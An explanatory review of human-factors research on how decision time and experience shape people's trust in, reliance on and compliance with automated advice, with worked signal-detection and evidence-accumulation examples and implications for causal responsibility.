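# How decision time and experience change human reliance on automated advice, and what that means for responsibility

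## Trust, reliance and compliance, and the two time scales on which they change

Automated advice is any output of an automated system that bears on a person's decision, such as an alarm, a classification or a recommendation. Pilots, control-room operators, doctors and drivers all work with it, and they usually make the final decision. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long asked how far people follow such advice and how far they should. The answer depends partly on how good the advice is and partly on time, meaning both how long a person has to make the decision and how much experience they already have with the system. These two time scales also matter when working out how much of an outcome was the person's own doing.

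Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two laboratory experiments in which students acted as factory quality inspectors, with rectangles on a screen in place of goods. The students saw one rectangle at a time and accepted or rejected it. Four in ten were "defective". Defective rectangles tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so students could not reliably tell them apart by sight. A light next to each rectangle turned red if an automated classifier sorted it as defective and green if it sorted it as intact. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact rectangle, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

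### Attitude and behaviour

Trust is the inspector's attitude towards the light. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. The inspector relies on the light when its colour shapes or settles the decision.

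Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator can trust an automated system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. Conversely, an inspector who has little trust in the light may follow it because the belt moves too fast for a proper look. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the act of depending on someone. Lee and See object that such definitions mix up the effect of trust with the effects of workload and self-confidence. Their objection is especially relevant to decision time, because if trust meant following the light, every effect of a faster belt would count as a change in trust.

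The inspector can also treat the two colours differently. Compliance means acting as the system indicates when it raises an alarm or recommends an action, here rejecting an item after a red light. Narrow reliance means taking no action because the system is silent or reports that all is well, here letting an item pass after a green light. Meyer (2001) raised this as a possible distinction, based on one experiment, in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, and later built a general analysis of warnings on it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

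The warning literature calls the second behaviour "reliance", but Lee and See and many others use that word for any dependence on automation. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, avoid the ambiguity by using "dependence" as the general term. Douer and Meyer use "reliance" in both senses within one paper. Below, "reliance" has the broad sense, and "narrow reliance" means the response to silence or a green light.

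### One inspector, two cutoffs

Signal detection theory is a standard mathematical account of decisions on uncertain evidence. It places each item on a scale by how strongly it looks defective, which here depends on its apparent length. Intact and defective items form two bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for the defective items. The distance between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d'. At d' = 0 the curves coincide, so looking at an item doesn't help to tell whether it is defective. Douer and Meyer adjusted the overlap so that some students worked at d' = 1, where the curves overlap heavily, and others at d' = 2.3, where they overlap much less.

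The inspector also needs a cutoff, the point on the line above which the answer is "defective". Its best position depends on how common defects are and what each mistake costs. If P is the probability of a defect, the inspector should reject once the evidence favours a defect by at least the ratio

β = [(1 − P) / P] × [(value of a correct acceptance − value of a wrong rejection) / (value of a correct rejection − value of a wrong acceptance)]

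and the matching cutoff on the line is c = ln β / d', where zero lies midway between the two curves. With the experiment's numbers β is (0.6 / 0.4) × (2 / 3) = 1, so an inspector without a light should put the cutoff at zero.

One of the classifiers in the experiments had a sensitivity of 2.3 and turned its light red for 87% of defective items and 13% of intact ones. Before the light comes on, the chance of a defect is 40%. It rises to 82% after a red light and falls to 9% after a green one. A sensible inspector replaces the old probability in the formula with the new one, as Douer and Meyer (2018) do in their derivation in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. A red light lowers β to about one seventh, and a green light raises it to about seven. For an inspector with d' = 1, the cutoffs are −1.95 after red and +1.95 after green. The inspector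 should therefore reject all but very short items after a red light and accept all but very long ones after a green light.

The gap between the two cutoffs measures how much weight the inspector gives to the advice. An inspector who ignores the light has one cutoff, so the gap is zero, while one who obeys it without looking has, in effect, an infinite gap. The best gap with this light is 3.9 for an inspector with d' = 1 and 1.7 for one with d' = 2.3, because an inspector who sees better needs less help. Strictly, the gap measures reliance, because Douer and Meyer calculate it from what people did, but they treat it as a measure of trust.

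### Too little weight, and too much

In the second experiment, 30 students, each with a sensitivity (d') of 1, worked with two lights. Both lights had a sensitivity of 2.3, but one divided its errors evenly between misses and false alarms, while the other was strongly biased towards red. The biased light missed almost no defects but also turned red for 65% of intact items, so only about half of its red signals were correct, compared with 99% of its green ones.

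| Light | Best cutoff after red | Observed after red | Best cutoff after green | Observed after green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors even | −1.95 | −1 | +1.95 | +1 |
| Leaning towards red | −0.4 | −0.1 | +4.6 | +0.6 |

With the even light, the students moved their cutoffs only about halfway to the best values. The shortfall in behaviour was smaller. Under the model, an inspector using the best cutoffs would follow the light about 98 times in 100, and one using the observed cutoffs would follow it about 90 times. The extra departures still did harm. The students' sensitivity using both their eyes and the light was 2.0, below the 2.3 of the light alone, so they would have done better by following the light without looking at the rectangles.

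This is under-reliance, which means giving advice less weight than its quality warrants. Douer and Meyer attribute it to people overestimating their own ability, but the students' ratings complicate that explanation. On a seven-point scale for telling good items from bad, the students rated the even light 5.9 and themselves 4.1, so they knew the light was better and could only have misjudged by how much.

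The results with the leaning light show why compliance and narrow reliance need separate measurement. After red, the students were close to the best cutoff. After green, they gave the light far too little weight, even though it was almost never wrong. An inspector with a cutoff of +0.6 after green throws out about one in seven intact items. The gap between the two cutoffs would not by itself show which colour the problem came from.

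False alarms seem to have reduced the students' confidence in the green light too, and two earlier experiments suggest the same effect. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students steer a cursor with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, some with the help of a spoken alert. People who rely on the alert's silence can keep their eyes on the steering. Students whose alert gave frequent false alarms complied less than those with a perfect alert, and they steered worse even while the alert was silent. Frequent misses appeared to lower only reliance in the narrow sense. The groups were small, with about eight people in each.

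Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, ran a cleaner test in 2012 with 60 students who searched blurred images for a target digit. Some blocks of trials had no cues, which gave each person's unaided cutoff as a baseline. Compliance was how far the cutoff dropped after a red cue, and narrow reliance was how far it rose after a green one. People relied on green cues when 95% of red cues were correct but not at all when only 75% were, although 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance, though with 15 people per group a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. So reliance and compliance are distinct but not independent, and false alarms seem to reduce both.

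The more famous cases involve over-reliance, which means giving advice more weight than it deserves. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe apparent over-reliance as a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of decision support. It also occurred in Meyer's 2001 laboratory experiment, where students kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end of the session. People can evidently give a good aid too little weight and a worthless one too much, as one would expect if they adjust to an aid's quality, but not enough.

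How often someone follows advice is not enough to show whether they rely on it too much or too little. The inspector with weak eyes would be right to agree with this light 98 times in 100, but the same rate would be over-reliance if the light were less accurate or the inspector's eyesight were better.

### Seconds and months

Sensitivity and the cutoffs are constants in these formulas, but for a real inspector they change on two time scales.

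The shorter time scale is the seconds of a single decision. Decision time is how long the inspector takes, and the time available is the limit the task sets, for instance through the speed of the belt. In Douer and Meyer's experiments each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, which is plenty of time. If a faster belt allowed only a glance and the inspector's sensitivity fell from 2.3 to 1, the best gap between cutoffs would widen from 1.7 to 3.9. A hurried inspector should therefore give the light more weight, provided that hurry weakens the inspector's own evidence and doesn't change the light's accuracy. Whether people under time pressure do this is an empirical question.

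The longer time scale runs across decisions, from a few dozen trials to months of work. Over this time, the inspector gets better at judging items, learns how often the light is wrong, gets tired and forms habits. Some of these changes appear within an hour. In the 2012 experiment, the unaided sensitivity of the groups with the weaker cues rose from 0.98 in the first block to 1.41 in the third. Narrow reliance showed no significant change between the two blocks with cues, and Wiczorek and colleagues conclude that it must have formed very quickly. But if people's own skill is rising, they should give the same cue less weight, so unchanged reliance can move away from the best value.

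The effects of the two time scales can also be hard to tell apart by watching someone's behavior. An inspector who accepts a green item in half a second may have had no time to look, or may have had ample time but learned over months that looking is rarely worth the effort.

### What a changing inspector does to responsibility

If a defective item gets through and injures someone, whether the inspector was responsible depends on what we mean by "responsible". Role responsibility is the duty that comes with the job, here to check every item. Causal responsibility is what the inspector's decisions contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility is liability to penalties or damages. Moral responsibility is deserving blame or praise.

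A person can easily have role responsibility for an outcome but little causal responsibility for it. Douer and Meyer cite the imagined case of a weapon operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise firing every time a light goes on. The operator has a formal role but contributes almost nothing, because they have no information beyond the light. Even a person with the authority to overrule a system has less causal responsibility than their role suggests if they seldom have good grounds to use that authority.

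Douer and Meyer proposed quantifying causal responsibility with the responsibility share, which is the fraction of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the system's output is known. Their calculation assumes that the probabilities describing person, system and environment stay the same over time (stationarity). To account for learning and fatigue, they suggest repeating the calculation at different times and checking whether the results stabilize. They leave decision time to future work.

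In the factory, that assumption hides a decline in the inspector's contribution. The inspector departs from the light ten times in 100 in the first month but only twice in 100 by the sixth, although the job description and the light stay the same. An average over the half-year describes neither month. The same decline could also have different causes. The firm may have sped up the belt, which would reduce the inspector's influence while leaving the duty and perhaps the liability unchanged. Or the belt speed may have stayed the same and the inspector simply stopped looking, in which case most people would judge the inspector quite differently.

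## How a decision forms over seconds, and where the advice enters it

An inspector's impression of a rectangle usually gets clearer the longer they look. Evidence accumulation models describe that process, while signal detection theory treats the whole look as a single reading on a scale. *Modelling decision-making biases* classes these models as the dynamic version, and signal detection theory as the static version, of one family of tests. The dynamic version predicts how long a decision takes as well as the person's answer, so response times can help to show how advice influenced that answer.

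### Adding up evidence

In these models the inspector takes in a stream of small, noisy impressions and keeps a running total. An impression that suggests a defect raises the total, and one that suggests an intact item lowers it. The inspector rejects the item when the total reaches an upper bound and accepts it when the total reaches a lower one. The average speed at which the total moves is the accumulation rate, which is higher for items that are easier to judge. Because the impressions are noisy, the inspector may judge the same item differently on different occasions and take a different amount of time to do so.

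The bounds set the balance between speed and accuracy. A lower bound makes responses faster but gives noise more influence over them (*Sequential sampling models in computational psychiatry*, 2013). Waiting longer improves accuracy because random fluctuations average out (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, 2026).

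Some illustrative numbers make the trade-off concrete. Suppose the total moves by half a unit per second on average, upwards for defective items and downwards for intact ones, and that noise gives it a standard deviation of one unit after one second. After t seconds the averages for the two kinds of item are t units apart, but the random spread has grown only to √t. The inspector's sensitivity is therefore

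d'(t) = t / √t = √t

which is 1 after one second and 2 after four seconds. If half of all items are defective, the total on this scale also equals the natural logarithm of the odds that the item is defective. A total of 2 means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or 88% certainty.

An inspector who stops when the total reaches a bound of b in either direction is right with probability 1 / (1 + e^−b) and takes 2b × tanh(b/2) seconds on average, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. With a bound of 2, the inspector is right 88% of the time and takes 3.0 seconds on average. With a bound of 1, the inspector is right 73% of the time and takes 0.9 seconds. Halving the bound from 2 to 1 cuts the average time by 70% and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points.

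The growth rate in this example is assumed, not measured. The square-root rule also requires each second to bring new, independent information. A blurred photograph contains limited information, so an inspector who keeps looking at it will stop improving. The general idea that more sampling helps has better support. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people who gathered more information before picking out a hostile ship were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.47. But that correlation compares different people, and those who gathered more information may also have been better at the task.

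### A rational inspector with one second or four

The inspector now has the even light described earlier, which has a sensitivity of 2.3 and is right for 87% of items. Half of the items are defective, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The inspector looks at each item for a fixed time and then answers.

A red light makes the odds of a defect about 7 to 1, which is 1.95 on the total's logarithmic scale. A rational inspector adds 1.95 to the total after a red light and subtracts 1.95 after a green one. The inspector therefore follows a red light unless the evidence from looking has fallen below −1.95.

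| | 1 second | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector's own sensitivity | 1 | 2 |
| Correct without the light | 69% | 84% |
| Follows the light | 98% | 91% |
| Overrules the light when it is wrong | 7% | 51% |
| Overrules the light when it is right | 1% | 2% |
| Correct with the light | 88% | 92% |

After one second, the total for an intact item averages −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1, so it rarely falls to the −1.95 the inspector needs to overrule a mistaken red light. After four seconds the average is −2, so the inspector overrules the mistake about half the time.

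The overall rate of following the light changes much less, from 98% to 91%. It could never fall far below 87%, because even an inspector with perfect sight would agree with the light whenever it was right. Agreement can therefore drop by seven points while the share of errors that the inspector catches rises sevenfold, with no change in the inspector's trust in the light.

This is a benchmark for judging people's actual decisions. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) says earlier research suggested that people shift their cutoff in the direction of the aid's diagnosis but not far enough, as the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment did with the even light. In the model that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) presents, a general tendency to accept advice improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt it when the person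 is more accurate.

### Head start, rate and bound

The rational inspector starts the total closer to the answer the light suggests. Real people might use the light differently, and each way of using it produces a different pattern of response times and errors.

If the inspector decides when to stop, with a bound of 3 (about 95% certainty), a decision without the light takes 5.4 seconds on average. A red light gives the total a head start of +1.95 towards rejection. When the light is right, correct rejections take 2.0 seconds. When it is wrong, the inspector mistakenly rejects 35% of the intact items, and these errors are just as quick because the total starts close to the rejection bound. Correct acceptances take 7.7 seconds because the total has to move back past zero to reach the opposite bound.

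Advice could instead change the accumulation rate, so its influence grows for as long as the person looks. Researchers often study this with race models, in which each answer has its own total and the first total to reach its bound determines the choice. Advice can make the total for the recommended answer grow faster (excitation) or the total for the other answer grow more slowly (inhibition). Strong excitation could push someone to the recommended answer without any evidence from the item, whereas with inhibition that answer still needs evidence of its own to reach the bound.

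Finally, advice could lower both bounds, for example because the inspector feels less need to check. This makes every answer faster and less accurate, whether the advice is right or wrong, but it doesn't favour the recommended answer. Lowering only the bound for that answer would favour it, but this is mathematically the same as a head start.

| How the advice acts | Correct answers when advice is right | Correct answers when advice is wrong | Errors when advice is wrong |
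|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | Faster | Slower | More, and fast |
| Excitation | Faster | Little change in speed | More, and fast |
| Inhibition | Little change in speed | Slower | More, but not faster |
| Lower bounds | Faster | Faster | More, and fast |

### What fitted models show

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted a race model to decisions in a simulated air traffic control task. Each of 24 people judged whether 2,400 pairs of aircraft on crossing paths would pass too close to each other, with up to eight seconds per pair. In half the trials, an automated aid displayed "conflict" or "non-conflict" next to the aircraft. The aid was right 90% of the time, about as often as the people were without it.

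When the aid was right, accuracy was 94%, compared with 89% on matching trials without it, but correct answers were no faster (2.08 seconds against 2.03). When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell to 73%, and correct answers took 2.48 seconds instead of 2.02. This is the pattern expected from inhibition, since a head start or strong excitation should have made correct answers faster when the aid was right.

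The fitted model led to the same conclusion. Its estimates of inhibition were about 10 to 13 standard deviations from zero, while those of excitation were two to three. The bounds barely changed. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version in which people took in the advice first and gained an initial step of evidence from it, but they found no support for that version.

Still, people whose accuracy rose most with right advice also tended to lose the most accuracy with wrong advice (a correlation of 0.79). The inhibition was smaller in the second session, though still substantial, so even this mechanism may change with experience.

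The incentives may have encouraged people to keep looking. The penalty for accepting wrong advice was nine times the penalty for rejecting right advice, and the researchers told participants that it was much larger, but not by how much. The aid was also no better than its users, so they had little reason to let it decide for them.

*Automated decision aids* (Loft and colleagues, 2023) varied the quality of the aid in the same kind of task. When the aid was right 75% of the time, people mostly treated its output as advice to weigh against their own evidence. When it was right 95% of the time, they accumulated evidence directly from the recommendation (excitation). People who did this more also reported more trust. One way trust could affect a decision within seconds, then, is by letting the aid supply some of the evidence that the person would otherwise have to collect.

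The bounds may also change when people have more to do. In their 2026 guide, Strickland and colleagues refitted data from an experiment in which some participants' blocks of trials included a second task, watching for particular aircraft call signs. Bounds were lower in blocks with the aid than without it. The evidence for inhibition was clear when people had the extra task, but evenly balanced when they did not. The refit is a teaching example with a simplified model, so it is weaker evidence than the original experiment, but it suggests that the balance between the mechanisms depends on the work.

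Wrong advice also slows people outside air traffic control. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), sleep technologists took 0.3 seconds longer to classify a segment of a conventional recording when the recommendation was wrong. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, people made visual judgments with advice from deepfake advisers. When the advice on hard items was wrong, they took about a tenth of a second longer to follow it than to reject it. If advice gave the recommended answer a head start, following it should have been faster, though people may handle advice from a face differently from advice on a display.

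*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) puts the head start at the centre. It proposes that effortless AI advice shifts the starting point so far that people need very little evidence to answer, and that deliberate obstacles in the interface could move it back to neutral. This hypothesis has no supporting data.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, offer some evidence for a head start. In each of two experiments, 46 people looked for fractures in X-rays and pressed a key to agree or disagree with advice that supposedly came from an AI or from humans. The fitted model suggested that people generally needed less evidence to agree than to disagree, which van Maanen and colleagues interpret as a prior preference for agreeing.

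This interpretation calls for caution. The experiments had no trials without advice, so they can't show what the advice changed. The model also let the amount of evidence needed depend on whether the advice was correct, which people could not know before judging the X-ray. In the air traffic study, Strickland and colleagues excluded a similar dependence as circular. And when the advice was correct in the second X-ray experiment, the estimates were reversed, with more evidence needed to agree than to disagree.

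People were 90 milliseconds slower when advice was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a human in one experiment, and 47 milliseconds slower in the other. In the model, this delay comes mainly from higher bounds, meaning more caution, and not from a difference in accumulation rates. The difference in bounds was small, and less certain in the second experiment. *A race to belief* (2025) concerns a different decision, whether to turn to an AI or a human informant. In that study, the accumulation rate favoured the AI for questions of knowledge and humans for social matters, while the starting point stayed close to neutral.

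Advice can save time when people have to search for information. In the hostile-ship task, people took about 16 sampling steps with the aid and 20 without it, and they were more accurate with it. Either a head start or lower bounds could explain the smaller number of steps. The air traffic display, by contrast, showed everything at once. Strickland and colleagues expect that an aid that reliably directs attention during a visual search would speed people up.

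### Advice before or after a first judgment

The timing of the light makes no difference to a rational inspector with a fixed viewing time, because adding 1.95 before looking gives the same total as adding it afterwards. If the order affects real people's decisions, they are combining the advice with what they see in some other way.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with an AI tool that gave a likelihood and a yes-or-no verdict for each finding. One group saw the AI's output with the image. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

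The radiologists who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed a provisional answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. The order had little effect on critical or life-threatening findings, which suggests that the radiologists judged those more independently.

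Neither order led people to weigh the advice well. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who diagnosed first probably gave it too little weight. Those who saw it from the start followed it more, but they also followed its mistakes, and their diagnoses were only marginally better. The sample was small, and Fogliato and colleagues chose images on which experts had disagreed, so the effect may be weaker in routine work. In earlier experiments with lay participants, answering first slightly improved predictions in one, made no difference in another, and reduced reliance on wrong advice in a third.

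Accumulation models suggest why late advice has less influence. Once the accumulated evidence reaches a bound, the person has an answer and stops collecting more. Advice that arrives afterwards can only matter if the person reconsiders, which Fogliato and colleagues note takes extra mental effort.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) shows an extreme case of advice arriving too late. In simulated medical emergencies, the system displayed its recommendation after a delay. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which it had a correct recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared. These decisions should not be counted as disregarded advice, because the participants never saw the recommendation.

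In one experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one condition, they answered alone first and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. When they had to reconsider in this way, they changed their answer 44% of the time.

The published percentages imply that the AI was right in about 64% of the contradictions, and that people switched about 59% of the time when it was right and only 16% of the time when it was wrong. They could evidently still tell good advice from bad after making a first judgment, although they rejected a good deal of correct advice. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%, but not significantly better than when they saw the advice from the start.

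If the person and the AI make the same mistake, this arrangement doesn't prompt a second look, because no contradiction appears. They made the same mistake in 1.9% of all trials. As a result, people ended up agreeing with a wrong AI verdict in 2.8% of trials, compared with 2.1% when they saw every verdict from the start.

In another of the experiments, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose whether to see the advice. Participants asked for it in 27% of trials and followed it more often than advice that appeared automatically. They probably asked when their own evidence was inconclusive, which is also when advice should have the most influence. Their overall accuracy was about the same whether they had this choice or the advice appeared automatically.

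The time people take after seeing advice may predict their reliance on it better than the time they take beforehand. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise. Those who took longer after the recommendation were more likely to revise and made larger changes, while the time they spent on the first answer predicted neither. Longer thought may lead people to change their minds, but the correlation could also arise because entering a new answer takes time.

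### When the system itself is slow

A slow system gives people time to look for themselves. If the light comes on after four seconds instead of one, the inspector in the worked example has twice the sensitivity by then and should catch half of the light's mistakes instead of 7%. Some designers have delayed advice deliberately, with a "slow algorithm" that appears to load while the user works on an answer. Fogliato and colleagues report that this and similar ways of making people think first have improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI, but have also made decisions take longer.

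Delay can also affect what people think of the advice. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes 2020 experiments by Efendić and colleagues in which people judged algorithms' predictions to be less accurate, and relied on them less, when they were generated slowly. The proposed explanation is that people see slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms, but they expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they don't take its effort as a sign of quality. Long waits can also make users frustrated and anxious, which could put them off a system even if they think it is accurate.

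Both effects reduce reliance, but only one is clearly justified. An inspector who has used the wait to examine the item has better evidence and should give the light less weight. If the inspector merely dislikes waiting, they have learned nothing about the item and should give the light less weight only if slow answers are less accurate. An experiment could separate the two effects by hiding the item during the delay, since any fall in reliance would then come from the waiting itself.

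## What happens when people have less or more time to decide

In the worked example of the rational inspector, a shorter look affects only the quality of the inspector's own evidence. A real deadline can also make people anxious and make copying the advice the quickest way to finish. Experiments with time limits combine these effects in different proportions, which helps explain why their results differ.

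### Less time to look

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) came close to isolating the effect of losing evidence. In the study, 129 people judged whether each of 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. After giving a first answer, they saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was correct on 92.3% of the pairs.

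The published averages imply that people who had ten seconds to look were right 68% of the time on their own and 80% with the system. With two seconds, the figures were 63% and 78%. The system therefore raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points after two seconds and 12 after ten, a statistically significant difference. People also changed their answers more often after the shorter look, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%.

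Hua and colleagues point out that the extra switching has a simpler explanation than greater trust in the system. People who have seen less make more mistakes, so they disagree more often with an accurate system and have more answers to change. A rough calculation from the averages supports this. People switched in about 45% of their disagreements after ten seconds, and the share was only a few percentage points higher after two seconds.

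Even in a hurry, participants gave the system too little weight, since copying it every time would have made them right 92.3% of the time. It is unclear whether hurrying also led them to accept more of its mistakes. Wrong advice cut accuracy by 44% when they had two seconds to look and by 31% when they had ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

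Experts may react to a deadline in a similar way. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after three quarters of that time, though late answers still counted. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on many of the others.

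Rosbach and colleagues measured alignment with the AI as

alignment = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the specialist's unaided estimate and "final" is the one made with the AI. A specialist who repeats the first estimate scores 0, and one who adopts the AI's estimate scores 1. Over 560 assessments, the average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. Rosbach and colleagues tested this difference with a paired t-test on each specialist's averages and found it significant (p = 0.005). The test was one-tailed, meaning that it looked only for an increase, but a two-tailed test would still give p = 0.01.

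However, the formula can give the same alignment whether a specialist moves toward the AI's estimate or away from it. Suppose a specialist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. A final estimate of 45% gives an alignment of 0.25, and so does a final estimate of 30%. If hurry simply makes estimates more erratic, alignment can rise even though the specialists give the AI no more weight. And because the AI was often far off, a real increase in alignment could have made the estimates better or worse.

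Rosbach and colleagues also expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, here the tendency to accept wrong advice that matches one's own mistake. Their measure of it fell instead, from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that hurried specialists accept advice whether or not it agrees with their own view. That is possible, but they did not test whether the drop could be due to chance.

### When copying the advice saves time

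Unlike the face recognition task, the puzzles in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) let people finish sooner by agreeing with the AI. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned one point, an acceptable one earned half a point, and any other earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so always copying it would have earned an average of 0.70 points per puzzle.

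Some people saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation alongside the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could then revise. A "mixed" group got a random mix of these two arrangements and puzzles without advice, and a control group had no AI. In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. Those under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another that turned red after 60 seconds on a puzzle, though they could keep working on that puzzle.

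| Arrangement | Seconds per puzzle, without → with timers | Points per puzzle | Agreement with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |

Without timers, the three arrangements with AI did not differ significantly in speed, score or agreement with bad advice. With timers, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster than the other two groups and agreed with bad advice significantly more often, but scored about the same. The rise in agreement from 41% to 59% was also significant.

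"Bad advice" here includes acceptable medicines as well as wrong ones. People could quickly check that an acceptable medicine would work, but finding the best one took longer. Someone in a hurry might knowingly settle for half a point, so the 59% probably overstates how often people copied the AI blindly.

Timers also changed the effect of seeing advice only occasionally. Earlier research had found that people rely more on advice when they see it less often. Without timers, the same happened here. When people in the mixed group saw advice first, they agreed with bad advice more than people who always saw it first. With timers, the two groups did not differ significantly. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised reliance, so seeing advice less often did not raise it further.

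The effect of a deadline also depends on which part of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw an AI's advice. Shortening the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, while shortening the time for the final answer usually reduced it. A likely reason is that reconsidering an answer takes extra effort. If so, people under a deadline tend to choose whichever response takes less effort at that moment, which is not always following the advice.

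### When the aid is no better than the person

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no sign that time pressure increased dependence on an automated aid. In their experiment, 45 novices searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with either 5 or 10 seconds per bag. They moved a small window across a greyed-out image, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they inspected. For half of the bags, a red or green signal showed whether an automated system had detected a threat. The system was right 85% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

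People with five seconds were right about 83.7% of the bags, compared with 90.4% for people with ten. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with and without the aid. Rieger and colleagues note that people had little reason to depend on the aid more, since they were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

Their sensitivity figures complicate this explanation. The system had a sensitivity of 2.59, compared with 2.81 for people given ten seconds and only 1.96 for people given five. By the earlier formula, the ideal gap between the cutoffs after a red and a green signal was about 1.6 for the ten-second group and 2.2 for the five-second group. The hurried screeners should therefore have given the signals more weight. They may have done so to some extent without the researchers noticing, because the researchers analysed accuracy, overall cutoffs, speed and the area searched,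 but not separate cutoffs for each colour. The groups were also small, with 21 people given five seconds and 24 given ten.

If someone did not answer before the deadline, the bag counted as safe. People missed more threats under time pressure, and some of those misses may have come from this rule rather than from a decision by the person or the system.

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, varied the quality of an aid that helped participants look for targets in a simulated drone mission. Participants depended on the aid more when they were short of time. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but when reliability was low, performance suffered under time pressure. A separate 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller also found more compliance under time pressure, according to *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a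 target identification task*.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that these earlier experiments may have used deadlines so tight that people had to depend on the aid. In another luggage experiment, Rieger and Manzey (2020) compared a highly reliable aid, a less reliable one and no aid, giving people as little as 4.5 seconds per bag. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) write in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that time pressure affected performance in this experiment with or without an aid, and that people agreed with many of the incorrect recommendations.

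A deadline should increase reliance most when the aid is much better than a hurried person, checking its advice takes time, and following it finishes the task sooner. All three conditions held in the alien puzzles when the advice came first. Under time pressure, people without the AI scored 0.51 and the AI scored 0.70, and checking the advice meant working through the rules. In the face experiment, the system was far better than the people, but following it saved no time, and people gave its advice only slightly more weight after a short look. In the luggage experiment, the system was only moderately better than hurried screeners, and any increase in reliance was too small to detect.

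### Accepting advice and accepting mistakes

People who rely more on imperfect advice will usually accept more of its mistakes, even if they are using it sensibly, as the rational inspector does after a one-second look. An increase in accepted mistakes therefore does not by itself show that people have become careless. It has to be weighed against what they could have achieved in the same time by relying on the advice less.

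In the puzzle experiment, hurried people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle, so they could complete about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn 22 points. Those who had to answer first took 55 seconds per puzzle, so they could complete about 22 and earn 17 points. Hurried people without the AI could earn about 14 points. In this rough comparison, seeing the advice first earned the most points, but it also produced the most agreement with bad advice.

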